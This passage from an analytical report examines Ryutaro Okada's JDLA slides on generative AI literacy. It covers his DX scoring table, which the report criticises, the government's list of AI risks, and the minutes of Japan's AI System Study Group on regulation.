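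JDLA sells the exam that Okada recommends on the basis of this diagnosis. That conflict of interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to want outside evidence for the diagnosis, and the slides contain little. I found no direct reply to this objection from Okada or JDLA. In his favour, JDLA gives the rules template away, and two of the three tests he recommends to working people belong to other bodies.

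### The score for a firm of 100 people

The brochure's most specific argument for teaching everyone is a table that scores a company's ability to carry out DX. Its copyright line names the firm Digital Growth Academia. Okada evidently thought the table important, because an earlier slide in the main part of his talk has almost the same title.

The table divides staff into five types. The first know nothing about digital technology, and the second understand it well enough to discuss it. The third can use the tools the company introduces. The fourth, called "planners" here, can work out where technology would help the business and make sound decisions about it. The fifth, the "builders", can develop and introduce the technology.

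Each uninformed person takes one point off the score, because they don't follow the vocabulary or see the benefits and so get in the way. People who only understand count for nothing either way. Each person who can use the tools adds a point. The number of planners is then multiplied by the number of builders, presumably because neither group achieves much without the other:

Score = users + (planners × builders) − uninformed

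The table applies this to five versions of a firm of 100 people.

| Uninformed | Understand | Can use tools | Planners | Builders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −90 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −65 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −20 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | +25 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 | +65 |

The first firm has ten builders but no planners to tell them what is worth building, so its score is 10 × 0 − 90 = −90, with each of the 90 uninformed colleagues subtracting one point. Replacing five builders with planners gives 5 × 5 − 90 = −65. If the other 90 then gain a basic understanding, the penalty disappears and the score rises to +25. If 40 of them also learn to use the tools, it rises to +65.

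The general idea is sensible. Many companies have bought software that their staff then ignored, and a few specialists can't do much about that alone. But the result depends heavily on the weights, and the deck gives no data for them. One uninformed person cancels out exactly one person who can use the tools, yet a warehouse worker who has never heard of a language model may not be obstructing anything.

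The score also changes oddly with the size of the firm. A firm of 1,000 with the same proportions as the second one would have 900 uninformed people, 50 planners and 50 builders. It would score 50 × 50 − 900 = +1,600, a high score, without teaching anyone. Even in the firm of 100, replacing ten uninformed people with five more planners and five more builders would give 10 × 10 − 80 = +20, nearly the same score as educating all 90. The table illustrates Okada's view that everyone should learn, but it isn't evidence for that view.

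### Rules, teaching and practice

In his slides, Okada recommends three steps for an organisation that wants to start using generative AI. First, it should write rules for its staff, and he offers JDLA's template for this. Second, it should teach people roughly how the technology works and what to watch out for, for which he offers the G exam. Finally, staff should try the tools within those rules and swap tips on social media or in groups such as JDLA's community for people who have passed its exams.

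This advice is reasonable even for a company that ignores the exam. With rules in place, cautious employees know what is allowed, and careless ones have less excuse for pasting a customer's contract into an AI tool. In the table, the third step moves people from the group scoring zero to the group scoring a point.

The slides also include advice on getting staff to take part. Managers should commit first, and the company should announce publicly that it recommends the exam, help with the fee and perhaps pay a bonus for passing. It should also run study sessions and give staff a way to propose ideas, such as a scheme for new businesses. Okada summed up the change he wanted as AI going from the company's business to each person's own.

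He described the use of ChatGPT in three stages, on a slide that credits no outside source:

1. Staff use the ordinary tool for general tasks such as drafting documents, brainstorming and gathering information.
2. The organisation sets up its own version, which can search internal documents and help to answer enquiries.
3. The organisation has software developed around a language model and redesigns the work itself. Okada counts this as DX.

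Suppose a town hall follows these stages with its letters to residents. At first a clerk asks ChatGPT to improve a draft. Later the clerk's tool can look up the town's own rules, and eventually the town may redesign the procedure so that most residents no longer need a letter. By then the gains could be much larger, but so could the damage from a mistake, because fewer people would read each answer before someone acted on it. Okada's three steps prepare staff well for the first stage. For the last stage, the town would also need engineers, testing and someone responsible for the system. His slides recommend the E qualification for people who develop such systems, but the three steps don't cover testing or who is responsible.

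### The risks on his slides

For risks to society, Okada relied on a list that the government's AI Strategy Conference drew up in May 2023. It has seven items:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- easier and more sophisticated crime
- disinformation that unsettles society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- the handling of generative AI in schools
- copyright infringement
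- job losses

The list does not include loss of control over AI. The deck's closest reference to it is in the G exam's syllabus, which covers "strong AI" and the singularity, the idea that AI might start to improve itself and surpass humans. Okada may have discussed loss of control elsewhere, but no statement was found.

Other slides soften the warning about jobs. According to one from Matsuo's laboratory, foreign interest in Japan is growing partly because the country is ageing and needs AI soon, while other countries worry more about unemployment. That is a fair point about Japan as a whole, but it doesn't address the risk to office workers in the jobs on Izaki's slides.

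Copyright appears in the slides mainly as a problem for users, in the warnings from JDLA's template. Apart from a general duty to collect and handle training data lawfully, the slides contain little about the dispute between AI companies and the artists and writers whose work the companies train on.

User literacy can reduce some of these risks. A trained employee is less likely to leak a client's data or fall for a faked voice, but can't tell whether a developer trained its model on stolen data or stop a criminal from using the model to write malicious software. Those risks arise while companies are building and releasing AI, so exams for office workers won't remove them.

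Okada showed one slide that goes further, an extract from the government's guidelines for AI businesses, which give developers, providers and users separate duties. Developers should build in security and keep watching for new risks after release. Providers should fix weaknesses and tell customers about failures. Users should stay within the intended uses and take responsibility for how they act on the output. The guidelines are voluntary, so they help most with companies that already mean to behave well.

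JDLA has also worked on the developers' side, through its study group on AI governance. According to JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #5* (2021), Ryoichi Sugimura of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology spoke to the group in November 2020. JDLA's outline of the group's public database, which Okada included in his slides, shows that it has places for a developer's research, compliance and risk management, and for outside checks such as whistleblowing. So the association understood that educating users was not enough, though the database only describes these controls and someone else has to impose them.

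### Regulation and his later statements

Ryutaro Okada held one government committee seat in his own right. Fifteen days after the Ehime talk, he attended the first meeting of the AI System Study Group (AI制度研究会). Matsuo chaired the group, which considered whether Japan needed a law on AI. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), list Okada under his JDLA title.

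The minutes give the members' opinions without names, so none can be attributed to Okada with certainty. Some members wanted as little new law as possible because they feared it would drive developers away. One suggested that developers of AI models should report regularly on how they manage risk, and also after serious incidents. Another worried about companies that use AI to judge job applicants. One member was glad that anyone could now try AI and wanted the risks to be clear to newcomers. This last opinion sounds like Okada's, but several others at the meeting could have expressed it.

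At the third meeting, in September 2024, the group heard from businesses. According to 内閣府's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), a lawyer from ABEJA argued that nobody can judge an AI system's risks without considering how it is used. He wanted the government to rely on existing laws and guidelines for each field rather than regulate the technology. He also wanted it to help train people who could recognise the risks of each use. An executive from the delivery company Yamato Transport thought that too much regulation would be a risk, which is close to Okada's slogan applied to the law.

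Okada attended the hearing, and the ABEJA lawyer's emphasis on trained people suits JDLA's approach. But his attendance doesn't show that he agreed with the speakers, even though one came from a company he says he co-founded. Some members were not persuaded, because they thought important matters sometimes needed binding law and existing laws might not keep up as AI became more capable.

The best evidence of his position on regulation is the group's interim report, which the members approved on 4 February 2025. 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that Okada was present and that nobody objected. The report aimed both to promote innovation and to deal with risks, and the government was preparing an AI bill based on it. After a public consultation that drew 4,557 comments, officials had added a passage on the importance of retraining and literacy. The passage matched Okada's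 earlier recommendations, although the minutes attribute the change to the consultation.

He therefore accepted a move towards legislation, which his Ehime slides had not called for. This is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because the talk was about what organisations should do for themselves, and a member can accept a compromise text without liking all of it.

Searches found no interview or press comment from 2025 or 2026 in which Okada gives his own view on regulation, copyright, AI safety or AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The only later talk found is a lecture to a study group of corporate IT users in the 2025 financial year. JUAS (2026), the users' association that ran the group, lists the lecture's subject as the latest trends in AI and technology that speeds up business, and spells Okada's given name with a different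 character. Judging only by the title, which is weak evidence, the message seems much the same as in Ehime.

Matsuo has updated the association's advice more visibly. In his September 2026 interview with 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, he still told companies that the most important thing was to use AI, starting with easy jobs such as paperwork. But he put more weight on controls than Okada's slogan does. He compared using AI to attack and governance to defence, and argued that a company with a solid defence can attack more boldly. He also warned that small companies could not reduce their AI risks to zero, and thought large ones were ahead in setting up controls.
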